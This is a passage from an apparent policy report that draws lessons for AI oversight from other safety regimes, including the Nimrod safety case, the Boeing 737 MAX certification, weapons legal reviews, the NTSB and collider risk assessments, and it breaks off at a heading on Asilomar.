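The board needs three members for a quorum. Its membership fell to two in January 2025 and to one in October, when acting chairman Thomas Summers' term ended. That left Patricia Lee as the only member (Shetty, 2025, *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk*). Before leaving, Summers delegated some powers to senior staff, including the power to require reports from the Energy Department (Exchange Monitor). The technical staff continued their work at the plants.

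After a year without a quorum, the board can no longer issue formal recommendations and can offer the department only nonbinding advice, according to The Spokesman-Review. That year ended in January 2026. DNFSB's *Press Releases* includes no announcement of a restored quorum, and its newest item reports Summers' departure, so the board probably still lacks a quorum. Without a formal recommendation, the Secretary has no 45-day deadline to meet. A body meant to check AI could avoid this weakness if its members stayed in office until their successors arrived, or if someone other than the president could fill a seat after a long vacancy.

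### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a large surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Investigators concluded that fuel had probably leaked into a compartment and touched a very hot pipe. Modifications made over many years, including the addition of equipment for refuelling in flight, had created this danger.

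The Nimrod had a safety case that should have revealed the danger. BAE Systems, the company responsible for the aircraft's design, prepared the safety case between 2001 and 2005 for the ministry team that managed the Nimrod fleet. QinetiQ, another defence company, was the independent adviser. In 2007 the government asked the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to examine what had gone wrong, and he published *The Nimrod Review* in October 2009.

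Haddon-Cave found that BAE had left about 40% of the hazards "open", or unresolved, and about 30% "unclassified", with no risk rating. BAE presented the work as finished without telling the ministry these figures. QinetiQ supported the safety case without checking it properly, and the ministry's team accepted it. The completed document rated the risk of fire from the hot pipe as tolerable. Haddon-Cave concluded that competent work would have found the danger and prevented the accident.

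The Nimrod had flown for more than 30 years and everyone involved assumed it was safe, so the safety case became paperwork to confirm what they already believed. AI developers could easily make the same mistake with a system that has worked well in thousands of earlier tasks, especially if they write the safety case after deciding to deploy it.

The ministry team was entitled to see the whole safety case and could have counted the open hazards itself, so secrecy was not the main cause. But its head was responsible for cutting costs and keeping aircraft available as well as for airworthiness. Haddon-Cave linked the poor work to years of spending cuts and reorganisation, during which safety received less attention. An outside regulator with no budget to protect would have had fewer reasons to accept an unfinished document.

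### The Military Aviation Authority

Haddon-Cave recommended an independent authority for military airworthiness, and the Ministry of Defence set up the Military Aviation Authority in April 2010. The authority writes the rules for military flying, certifies new types of aircraft, approves the organisations that design and maintain them, and audits the armed services. Its head does not command squadrons or buy aircraft. Since 2015 it has been part of the Defence Safety Authority, which also has a separate branch that investigates accidents.

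The reform also made responsibility more personal. Named officers, called duty holders, must keep the risk to life from their aircraft tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. They range in seniority from the commander of an air station to the head of the service. A duty holder who finds a risk too high must reduce it, pass it to a more senior duty holder or stop flying. The authority checks how duty holders manage risk and can require changes, but the duty holders remain responsible.

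The authority still belongs to the ministry, whose ministers also decide what to buy and which wars to fight. Its place inside the ministry gives it access to secret evidence without lengthy negotiation, and its inspectors often know the aircraft from their own service. But some of them will later return to the organisations they inspected, and a defence secretary who wanted a weaker regulator could cut its budget or rewrite its charter without passing a law. The British arrangement protects safety mainly from commanders and project managers, and much less from the ministry's own leadership.

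The authority's certification has not prevented every failure. The army's Watchkeeper drone, which flew and landed largely by itself, entered service in 2014 after long delays, and the army lost five in crashes between 2014 and 2018. In the 2018 accident, the drone touched the runway, but its software did not register the landing in time. It veered onto the grass and began to climb again. Its operator did not understand what the drone was doing and shut down the engine, and it glided into a tree. Nobody was hurt in any of the five crashes, and investigators published detailed reports on the causes.

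### Who approves British military AI?

The Ministry of Defence published its main directive on AI, JSP 936, in November 2024. It applies five ethical principles that the ministry adopted in 2022, including human responsibility, reliability and the reduction of bias. Each major part of the ministry, such as the army or the procurement agency, appoints a senior officer for responsible AI. Project teams must assess the ethical risks of their systems and keep the assessments up to date. Riskier projects need approval at a higher level. A routine project can get approval within its own organisation, and the most serious cases go to the ministry's leadership or to ministers.

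The Canadian directive on automated decisions uses a similar scale. Ministers answer to Parliament, which is an advantage, but Parliament may know nothing about a secret system. The British directive leaves the existing safety regulators in place. An aircraft flown by AI would still need certification from the Military Aviation Authority, which could object even if the project's own officer found the ethical risk acceptable.

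The ministry also has an AI ethics advisory panel, whose members include academics, lawyers and people from industry and civil society. It advises on policy but cannot approve or reject a system. In December 2023 a House of Lords committee asked the government to let the panel examine how the armed forces apply the principles to autonomous weapons, and to publish the panel's minutes. Experts who see only the policy cannot tell whether a particular weapon follows it. Giving a few of them security clearances would partly solve this, as the Drell panel showed.

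### Legal reviews of new weapons

International law also requires many states to review new weapons. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. More than 170 states have joined the protocol. The United States has not, but it reviews its weapons under its own policy.

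Each state conducts the review itself. In Britain, military lawyers at the ministry's doctrine centre conduct it with advice from engineers and doctors. In the United States, lawyers in each military department do so. Reviewers in both countries ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it would cause unnecessary suffering, and whether forces can aim it at a military target and limit its effects. Article 36 does not require a state to publish or share the result. In many countries, it is uncertain whether a review procedure even exists. Ukraine told a United Nations meeting in September 2026 that some members of the protocol have no effective review, while some non-members do (United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026)).

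#### Why learning systems are hard to review

A traditional review assumes that the weapon will stay the same. Once lawyers know how far a shell's fragments travel, they can rely on the same assessment for years. The tank-hunting drone described earlier is harder to assess because its behaviour depends on its training data and on what it encounters in the field. It may recognise tanks in a desert but mistake a tractor for one in a village. If engineers retrain it every month, the lawyers' review may soon be out of date. A weapon that continued to learn during a mission could change before anyone could review it.

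The drone also takes over part of a decision that lawyers normally leave to commanders. Before an attack, a commander must judge whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Lawyers reviewing a weapon cannot make that judgment for every future attack. But if the drone chooses its own target hours after launch, they must establish where, when and against what a commander could lawfully send it. To do this, they need good test results, and they may need engineers to explain the results.

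At the September meeting, states discussed when a modified weapon should need another legal review. Britain proposed one for any change with a "material" effect on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its expected effects. It chose "material" because lawyers who review weapons already know the term. Mexico, Ukraine and Australia wanted tests in realistic simulations. Britain would have required simulations only when necessary, since other evidence might be enough. According to a later United Nations transcript, the chair used "material" throughout the next draft because he found "substantially" too ambiguous. The clearer term helps, but small updates that add up to a large change remain a problem, as they do under the Pentagon's directive.

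### Did the UN weapons conference agree a duty of review?

These discussions took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so any one can block an agreement. A group of government experts had worked since 2024 on possible elements of an agreement on autonomous weapons and adopted its final report on 4 September 2026.

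The experts' description of an autonomous weapon depends on what the system can do, not on what its designers intended. The chair stated this understanding for the record before the group adopted its report, according to a United Nations transcript. The description is broader than the Pentagon's approach, which exempts some weapons because nobody intends them to operate autonomously. But both use the same definition of a specific group of targets.

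The elements on legal review were weaker. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, had argued in March that Article 36 already legally requires weapons reviews and that the text should become a basis for binding rules. The chair instead changed the passage on reviews to allow for different national obligations. Turkey, which has not joined the protocol, then declared that each state would review weapons only according to its existing duties.

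The final report also dropped language that would have helped reviewers decide what to test. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) lists the deletions, which include references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It says states including Russia and the United States weakened the text. The chair emphasised what remained, including a requirement that people be able to understand the use and expected effects of such a weapon (United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). Russia told the same meeting that existing law was sufficient and that states should choose their own methods of human control.

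The CCW's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without agreeing on any new duty to review weapons. Members gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop" (Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*).

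By September, 70 members of the convention, about 55% of the total, had supported negotiations on binding rules, but the convention decides by consensus, so a majority is not enough. The UN disarmament chief still called the outcome a "significant achievement" because a treaty remains possible, but Brazil's ambassador told reporters that technology was moving faster than diplomacy (WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026)).

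A future agreement could require states to have a review procedure, repeat the review after material changes and exchange information about their methods. Britain has supported voluntary exchanges of such information. States could describe how they test a weapon without revealing its weaknesses, much as the Drell panel published its main findings and kept the technical secrets classified. Turkey has insisted that the current text must not require anyone to share source code or training data, so a foreign inspector is unlikely to see either.

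## Aircraft certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

States rarely let foreigners examine their weapons, but they routinely accept each other's approvals of airliners. An airline in Indonesia or Ethiopia can buy an American aircraft largely because the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), has checked the design. Airliners have an excellent safety record under this system, with one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights worldwide, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. After two of the aircraft crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people, the FAA commissioned the review from nine foreign regulators, NASA and some of its own staff.

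### How an airliner gets its certificate

Regulators call the approval of a design type certification. It often takes about five years:

1. The manufacturer applies, and the regulator settles which rules the design must meet. If the aircraft is a new version of an old one, the unchanged parts can often follow older rules.
2. The two sides agree how the manufacturer will show that it meets each rule.
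3. Engineers work out how each system could fail and rate how bad the result would be.
4. The manufacturer tests the aircraft on the ground and in the air. The regulator's pilots fly some of the tests.
5. The regulator issues a type certificate for the design. Each finished aircraft also needs its own certificate.
6. Once the aircraft is in service, the manufacturer and airlines report faults. The regulator can order repairs or ground the fleet.

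The rating in step 3 determines how rare a failure has to be.

| Rating | Typical result | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, and possibly some injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A crew that may not cope, and a few serious injuries or deaths | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

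The last figure comes from a rough calculation. Older airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in their systems caused about a tenth of those accidents. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed one such accident per 10 million flight hours. They then assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally among them.

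A billion flight hours is about 114,000 years, so nobody can confirm this figure by testing. Engineers instead combine the failure rates of individual parts. If two sensors each fail once in 100,000 hours, both should fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. This holds only if the failures are independent, and ice might block both sensors at once. The rules therefore also forbid any design in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. This ban does not apply to failures rated less severe than catastrophic, so rating a failure too low can remove an important protection.

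### Why Boeing's employees do many of the checks

US law lets the FAA delegate checks to qualified people outside the government. Since 2009, Boeing has had a unit for this work under the Organization Designation Authorization programme. Employees in the unit decide on the FAA's behalf whether parts of a design meet the rules. At the time of the crashes, the unit had about 1,500 members, and the FAA office overseeing them had a few dozen staff.

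Most aviation regulators delegate some certification work. Hiring enough engineers to repeat all the manufacturer's work would be very expensive, and the government might struggle to recruit them. Delegation should also let the regulator's own experts concentrate on the newest and most dangerous features.

A survey that Boeing carried out in 2016, while seeking approval for the aircraft, showed the conflict of interest, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Of the authorised employees who replied, 39% perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Private auditors hired by AI companies could face similar pressure.

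### What the flight-control software did

Boeing developed the 737 MAX to compete with a new Airbus model that used less fuel. The MAX's engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and sat in a different position, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to make the aircraft handle acceptably. MCAS automatically moved the horizontal stabiliser, a small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

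The aircraft had two sensors that measured the angle at which its wings met the air, but MCAS used only one of them at a time. If that sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS pushed the nose down. The pilots could raise it with a switch, but MCAS could activate again seconds later.

Boeing originally designed MCAS for steep turns at high speed, and it could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. Flight tests then showed that the aircraft also handled badly near a stall at low speed. In March 2016 two senior Boeing managers approved a version for those conditions that could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at a time.

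### How Boeing rated the danger

Boeing considered what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake, and rated the failure as major in normal flight and hazardous in some more extreme conditions. Neither rating triggered the ban on single points of failure, so a design that relied on one sensor could pass.

These ratings assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds. In November 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds in a simulator and had called the result "catastrophic". If Boeing had adopted that rating, the rules would have required a design that could survive the failure of one sensor. The result should have prompted more tests, even though one slow response does not prove that most pilots would be slow, because a test pilot expects things to go wrong and an airline pilot on a routine flight usually doesn't.

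Boeing also made it easier to meet the numerical limit for hazardous failures, which should happen no more than once in 10 million flight hours. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had multiplied the chance of an MCAS fault by 1 in 1,000, its figure for the chance that the aircraft would be flying in the relevant conditions. MCAS could then fail as often as once in 10,000 flight hours and still meet the limit. The 1-in-1,000 figure came from guidance on choosing flight tests, and using it this way was not standard industry practice.

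The 737 MAX, like the Nimrod, was still dangerous after its safety paperwork was finished. After strengthening MCAS in 2016, Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what single or multiple failures could do. It also never used a simulator to test how pilots would cope with the several alarms a faulty sensor could set off.

### What the FAA did not know

Boeing had a strong financial reason to make MCAS look unimportant. It wanted pilots of the previous 737 to switch to the MAX after a short computer course, without simulator training. Its contract with Southwest Airlines required a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA insisted on simulator training. Southwest had ordered 200 and could buy 191 more, so the discount could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million.

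The House committee compared what people at Boeing knew with what they told the regulator.

| Date | What people at Boeing knew | What the FAA knew |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | A test pilot had needed more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS | The committee found no sign that Boeing shared the result, though at least four authorised employees knew of it |
| June 2013 | Staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an older system, partly to avoid closer scrutiny | The committee found no evidence that the authorised employee who agreed to the plan told the FAA |
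| March 2016 | Managers had approved the stronger MCAS | FAA officials agreed, hours after that approval, to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, unaware of the change |
| June 2016 | An authorised employee was worried about repeated activation and false sensor readings | The employee did not pass on the concerns |
| August 2017 | A warning that the two sensors disagreed did not work on most of the aircraft | Boeing told the FAA only after the first crash |

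Democratic staff wrote the report, and its language is often harsh. But much of the evidence comes from Boeing's own emails and records, and the committee acknowledged that some of these omissions broke no rules. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA. A jury acquitted one of them of fraud the following year.

The FAA also failed to understand information it had. Some of its staff may have been briefed on MCAS, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, but the certification documents did not make clear which sensors the system used or how far it could move the stabiliser. Boeing had scattered the description across revisions of documents for the previous 737 and not updated some of them after the redesign. Some FAA engineers in the office overseeing Boeing had little experience with the technology.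 The Transportation Department's inspector general, quoted in AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues*, found a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS at the FAA.

Investigators disagreed about whether delegation itself was to blame. The House committee concluded that the FAA had delegated too much. The joint review held that extensive delegation can be safe if the regulator stays closely involved, which the FAA had not done. The events of 2015 and 2016 partly support the joint review's position. Delegation had put people with the right expertise in a position to spot problems, and these authorised employees asked about both the single sensor and the repeated activation before the aircraft entered service. But their colleagues could dismiss their concerns, and the FAA never heard about them.

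Boeing and the FAA maintained that the certification had followed the regulations. If they were right, an aircraft can meet every rule and still be dangerous. The joint review warned that this becomes more likely as systems grow more complex, because the people writing the rules cannot foresee every way the parts will interact.

### Why the first crash did not ground the fleet

On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air crew flying to Jakarta encountered the fault that would cause the same aircraft to crash the next day. A mechanic had just installed a refurbished sensor, and its false readings made MCAS repeatedly push the nose down. A third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew to cut the electric power to the stabiliser. They landed safely, but the captain did not record in the maintenance log that they had used the cut-off switches. The next day's crew had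 no such help, and MCAS activated more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

Nine days later the FAA ordered airlines to give pilots a procedure for a stabiliser that moves by itself. The order did not mention MCAS, because officials had deleted a reference to it from a draft. Boeing described the software to airlines on 10 November, after some had asked about it.

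In December the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the 737 MAX could have 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, killing more than 2,900 people. If the fleet flew for 30 to 45 years, that would be about one crash every two or three years. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The risk over the next few months probably seemed much lower than the lifetime figure, because only a few hundred of the aircraft were in service and pilots now had a procedure to follow.

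The procedure was less reliable than it looked. On 10 March 2019, a false sensor reading set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight. The pilots cut power to the stabiliser, as the procedure required, but then had to move it with a hand wheel, which becomes very hard to turn at high speed. They eventually restored power, and MCAS activated again. The aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board.

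China, the European Union and Canada grounded the aircraft before the FAA did on 13 March. The FAA had said repeatedly that it did not have the data to justify grounding the fleet. Boeing had to show that the aircraft was safe before it was certified, but after the first crash the FAA in effect wanted proof that it was dangerous. An oversight body for AI could reverse this burden of proof by suspending a system after a serious accident until its operator explains the cause.

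The FAA let the aircraft return to service in November 2020. FAA (2022) identifies three problems with MCAS: it relied on one sensor, issued repeated commands and had too much power over the stabiliser. The new software compares readings from both sensors, activates only once per event and leaves the pilots enough control to overcome it.

### The 2020 law and the return of delegation

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It kept delegation but changed the terms:

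- The FAA must approve the employees who act on its behalf and give them advisers at the agency.
- Manufacturers may not interfere with those employees' work.
- Manufacturers must tell the FAA about systems that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command, and face penalties if they conceal such information.
- The FAA must check the assumptions about human behaviour behind a critical design feature before it delegates approval of that feature.

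Critics doubted that the FAA would be firm enough to make these changes work. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee had found that Boeing improperly influenced simulator tests of pilots' reactions while the FAA was deciding whether to let the aircraft fly again. In February 2021, the Department of Transportation inspector general's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* concluded that it was unclear whether the FAA could spot future high-risk problems at Boeing's unit. The FAA accepted all 14 of the inspector general's recommendations.

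The 2020 law also created an expert panel to study safety culture at companies with delegated powers. The panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, interviewed over 250 people and published 53 recommendations in February 2024. It found that senior managers and other employees at Boeing had very different views of the company's safety culture. Boeing had reorganised its unit so that managers had fewer opportunities to pressure the authorised employees, but the panel thought retaliation was still possible.

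A month earlier, a panel had blown out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight because Boeing had assembled the plane without the bolts that should have held the panel in place. Nobody died, but the FAA limited production of the aircraft and sent more inspectors to the factories.

By then Boeing had lost one of its delegated tasks. The FAA had taken over issuing the final certificates for individual 737 MAX aircraft in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In September 2025 it let Boeing issue some of them again, with Boeing and the FAA alternating weeks, which gives FAA inspectors more time to watch production during Boeing's weeks. This is a sensible way to restore delegation, since the FAA can compare the two sets of inspections and take the task back if Boeing's are worse. But the inspections check only whether each finished aircraft matches the approved design, and the fault in MCAS was in the design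 itself.

### Who investigates accidents

A regulator that investigates a crash may have to decide whether its own approval was a mistake. The United States therefore assigns civil aviation accident investigations to a separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). It began in 1967 with administrative ties to the Department of Transportation, and a 1974 law made it fully independent. The president appoints its five members with the Senate's consent, and no more than three may belong to the same party.

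The NTSB cannot write rules, ground aircraft or fine anyone, so it has no such decisions to defend. It determines the probable cause of an accident and makes recommendations. The Transportation Department must reply within 90 days to any recommendation addressed to it. International practice separates the search for causes from the assignment of blame, which may help witnesses speak more freely. US courts cannot use the board's reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

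This arrangement is weak because the regulator can ignore good advice. In 1972 a cargo door came off an American Airlines DC-10 over Ontario, and the crew managed to land. The NTSB recommended changes to the door and the cabin floor. The FAA did not require them and instead accepted the manufacturer's informal promise to improve the door. In 1974 the same kind of door failed on a Turkish Airlines DC-10 near Paris, and all 346 people on board died.

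The NTSB helped the Indonesian and Ethiopian authorities investigate the 737 MAX crashes. In September 2019, before Indonesia had finished its final report, the board recommended that the FAA re-examine its assumptions about how quickly pilots respond when several alarms sound at once. That advice also applied to other aircraft. An AI investigator could likewise make recommendations that apply to every operator of the same model, but only if operators had to preserve the system's records and hand them over.

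### Confidential reports from pilots

Investigators learn from accidents, but dangerous mistakes usually do not cause one. In 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia because its crew had misunderstood an instruction about altitude. Another airline's crew had made nearly the same mistake six weeks earlier and survived. They told their company, but nobody warned pilots at other airlines.

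The FAA set up a national reporting system in response, and NASA has run it since 1976. A pilot, controller or mechanic describes what went wrong, and NASA's analysts may call for details. They then remove the name and other identifying details, add the report to a public database and alert the FAA or the industry to urgent dangers. NASA runs the system because pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences.

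If someone unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within 10 days, the FAA will generally not impose a penalty, although it may still record the violation. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents. Some careless people therefore escape punishment, but the FAA learns about many mistakes it would otherwise never hear of.

The reports cannot show how common a problem is, because filing them is voluntary, and they do not guarantee that anyone will act. In November 2018, after the Lion Air crash, a 737 MAX captain used the system to complain that the flight manual was "criminally insufficient", but the fleet flew for four more months. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) nevertheless treats aviation reporting as one possible model for monitoring AI in use. Engineers at an AI company or a power utility may notice near misses that no outsider can see, and they have as much reason as pilots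 to fear for their jobs.

### Machine learning in aircraft

Aviation regulators already have strict rules for ordinary software. They sort it into five levels by how much harm a failure could do. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) explains that at the highest level, developers must link each requirement for the aircraft to particular lines of code and to tests of that code. They must also be able to trace every line back to a requirement. Code that serves no requirement counts as a fault even if it works.

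This method does not work for machine learning. A neural network that recognises runways contains millions of numbers learned from pictures, and no engineer can say which requirement each one serves. Zietsman's further argument, that AI may respond differently to the same input, is true of many chatbots, but a fixed network in an aircraft can be built to give the same answer every time. It is harder to show that the network will give a safe answer to a picture that nobody tested.

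The European Union Aviation Safety Agency published its first proposed rules for AI in November 2025. The EU's AI Act leaves the approval of aircraft to aviation law, but new aviation rules must take account of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The agency's proposal covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them, but not yet more advanced automation that acts largely by itself. Developers would have to define the conditions in which a system may operate, keep records of the data used to train it, and show statistically how well it performs. European and American experts are also writing an industry standard, ED-324, which is due in December 2026.

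It will be hard to show statistically that a neural network meets the limit for catastrophic failures. If a runway detector makes no mistakes in 3 million independent test landings, its true error rate could still be as high as about one in a million (with 95% confidence), which is far too high if one error could destroy the aircraft. A conventional device, like the one suggested earlier for protecting a grid's transformers, could check the network's answer against other instruments. This would reduce the problem, provided that the device and the network don't fail for the same reason.

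The FAA set out its approach to AI in a nonbinding 2024 roadmap. The roadmap distinguishes "learned" AI, which stops changing before it enters service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in use. The FAA plans to start with low-risk uses. It can assess a learned system much as it assesses other designs, but a learning system would need repeated checks while in service.

European regulators have also concentrated on systems that finish learning before they enter service. An airline can still collect flight data, and the manufacturer can use it to train a better version, but the new version is a design change and needs approval before aircraft use it. This slows improvements, including some that would make flying safer, but it also means that regulators, pilots and accident investigators know which version was flying.

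## Reviews of colliders and dangerous pathogen research

Aviation regulators can make flying safer by investigating crashes, but learning from accidents fails if the first one could harm everyone. Two kinds of research have raised this possibility. Some people feared that a particle collider, which smashes atomic nuclei together at nearly the speed of light, might create something that would destroy the Earth. Biologists who make a virus more contagious to study it could start a pandemic if the virus escaped.

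The danger from viruses is much easier to take seriously than the danger from colliders. Laboratory workers have caught diseases from their samples many times, while a collider disaster would require kinds of matter that nobody has observed. But the collider reviews are a good record of how experts reason about a catastrophe that has never happened, because physicists published detailed arguments for the safety of their machines and critics answered them in public.

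### The Brookhaven collider

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to start a collider that would smash gold nuclei together. After people worried in print that it might create a black hole, the physicist Frank Wilczek wrote a reply that dismissed the idea but mentioned a different disaster, which he considered "not plausible". According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), by the legal scholar Eric Johnson, this attempt to calm people seems to have started the controversy.

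Wilczek's disaster scenario involved a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter containing strange quarks, which ordinary atoms lack. In theory, a strangelet might turn the nuclei it touched into more strange matter until it had converted the whole planet. For this to happen, strangelets would have to exist, remain stable and form in the collider. They would also need a negative electric charge, because a positive one would repel nuclei. Theory strongly favoured a positive charge.

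The laboratory asked four physicists to study the danger: Wit Busza, Robert Jaffe and Wilczek himself, all from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Jack Sandweiss of Yale (Johnson, *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, 2016). They concluded in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* that well-established physics "firmly excluded" such disasters and that the laboratory had no reason to delay. A separate team at CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, also found the collider safe. The collider started in 2000.

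Both teams relied partly on cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space:

1. Some cosmic rays are heavy nuclei, and they hit the Moon and one another with as much energy as the nuclei in the collider.
2. If such collisions could make a dangerous strangelet, one would probably have destroyed the Moon by now or made stars explode.
3. The Moon has survived for billions of years and stars do not explode that often, so the collisions are very unlikely to be dangerous.

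The comparison is inexact because two nuclei in a collider meet head-on, so some of the debris may almost stop, while debris from a cosmic ray keeps moving fast through whatever the ray hit. A strangelet that would survive in a laboratory might therefore break up inside the Moon. The physicists needed further assumptions about how strangelets behave to rule this out.

### The Large Hadron Collider

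CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC) is far more powerful than Brookhaven's machine. In 2003 a group of six physicists, most of them from outside CERN, found that the LHC posed no danger. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) updated that study shortly before the machine started and confirmed its conclusion. Its five authors, four of whom worked at CERN, estimated that cosmic rays hitting Earth had already produced collisions equivalent to about 100,000 LHC research programmes.

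The Earth's survival is weaker evidence that colliders are safe than it seems, because nobody would be here to consider the question if the planet had been destroyed. Ellis and colleagues therefore also considered the Sun, white dwarfs, neutron stars and other bodies.

The argument about black holes changed twice in nine years, as Johnson shows in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017).

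| Year | Why black holes were not a danger | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Colliders have far too little energy to make one | New theories, in which space has extra dimensions, suggested that the LHC might |
| 2003 | A tiny black hole would evaporate almost at once | Physicists expect this evaporation but have never observed it |
| 2008 | Even if black holes lasted, cosmic rays would have made them too, and very dense stars that would have trapped them still exist | The argument depends on detailed knowledge of those stars, and one astrophysicist disputed parts of it |

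Johnson does not conclude that the LHC is dangerous. Physicists can reasonably call the changes progress, since the 2008 argument should hold even if black holes do not evaporate. But the general reassurance that leading physicists gave in 1999 lasted only a few years. The LHC has since run for more than a decade without harm, but this is weak evidence that the reviews were good, because a safe machine would have caused no harm even if its review had been poor.

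### Physicists judging physics

The reviewers all came from the field they were judging, and some had a great deal to lose if they found a danger. Busza led one of the experiments at the Brookhaven collider. Johnson points out that a delay there could have benefited its competitor CERN. No outside regulator had to accept the safety argument for either the Brookhaven collider or the LHC. Opponents asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop the LHC in 2008, but the judge ruled that the American share of the project was too small to give the court jurisdiction.

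Using physicists as reviewers was defensible, because few other people could have checked the calculations and the disaster they were assessing would have killed them too. They also published their reasoning, so anyone could look for mistakes.

The physicist Adrian Kent was more concerned about scientists' habits of thought than about their self-interest. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, he notes that scientists often ignore a hypothesis with a 1% chance of being right, because science would otherwise move too slowly. When an error could lead to a global catastrophe, he considers even a one-in-a-million chance of error "far from negligible". He recommends having one team argue that an experiment is safe and another look for flaws in the argument, which Brookhaven could have done at little cost.

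Kent's *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* also questions how reassuring the risk estimates should be. The CERN team used cosmic-ray evidence to put the risk from the Brookhaven collider below about 2 in 100 million. In a world of 6 billion people, that limit corresponds to 120 expected deaths. The figure was an upper bound, and the true risk may well have been zero, but an ethics committee would be unlikely to approve a medical trial because it was expected to kill at most 120 people.

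### When the safety argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, developed this concern mathematically. When experts calculate the probability of a disaster, they assume that their own argument is sound. It may not be, because the theory could be wrong, the model could leave something out or somebody could have made a mistake in the arithmetic. If X is the disaster and A means that the safety argument is sound, the full probability is:

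P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

P(X|A) is the probability of disaster that the experts calculated, and P(not A) is the chance that their argument is flawed. P(X|not A) is the probability of disaster if it is flawed.

Suppose that a review puts the risk from an experiment at 1 in a trillion. Suppose also that 1 in 1,000 such reviews contains a serious flaw, and that the chance of disaster in those cases is 1 in 100,000. These figures are invented, but they show how the formula works:

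- **If the argument is sound:** 1 in a trillion × 0.999, or about 1 in a trillion.
- **If the argument is flawed:** 1 in 100,000 × 1 in 1,000, or 1 in 100 million.

The total is about 1 in 100 million, which is 10,000 times the risk given in the review. Johnson reports a spoken estimate of collider risk below 1 in 10⁴⁰, but using that figure in the example would leave the total almost unchanged.

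The usual reply is that nobody can estimate the formula's terms for flawed arguments. Reviews of possible global disasters are too rare to show how often they go wrong. The probability of disaster if an argument is flawed is even harder to judge, since a bad proof that a bridge will stand does not make the bridge fall. If that probability were 1 in a trillion instead of 1 in 100,000, the total would drop back to about 1 in a trillion. Critics and supporters of any experiment could each choose numbers that justify their position.

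The philosopher Huw Price answers a similar complaint about AI in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023). He argues that risk managers often have to work with imprecise and disputed probabilities from expert opinion, and have no alternative when doing nothing is also a choice. He accepts that tiny probabilities can lead to absurd caution, but thinks this objection has little force for AI because the probabilities people claim are far from tiny.

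The formula cannot decide a case by itself, though Price is right that a decision cannot wait for perfect numbers. Its best use is to show reviewers where to spend their time. Once the calculated risk is far below the rate at which experts make mistakes, reviewers gain more from a second argument that rests on different assumptions than from refining the first. In the example, two independent arguments, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of a flaw, would both be flawed in only one case in a million, and the total risk would fall to roughly 1 in 90 billion. Reviewers would have to check that no single error could undermine both arguments, the way ice can block both of an aircraft's sensors.

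### Asilomar and the recombinant DNA committee

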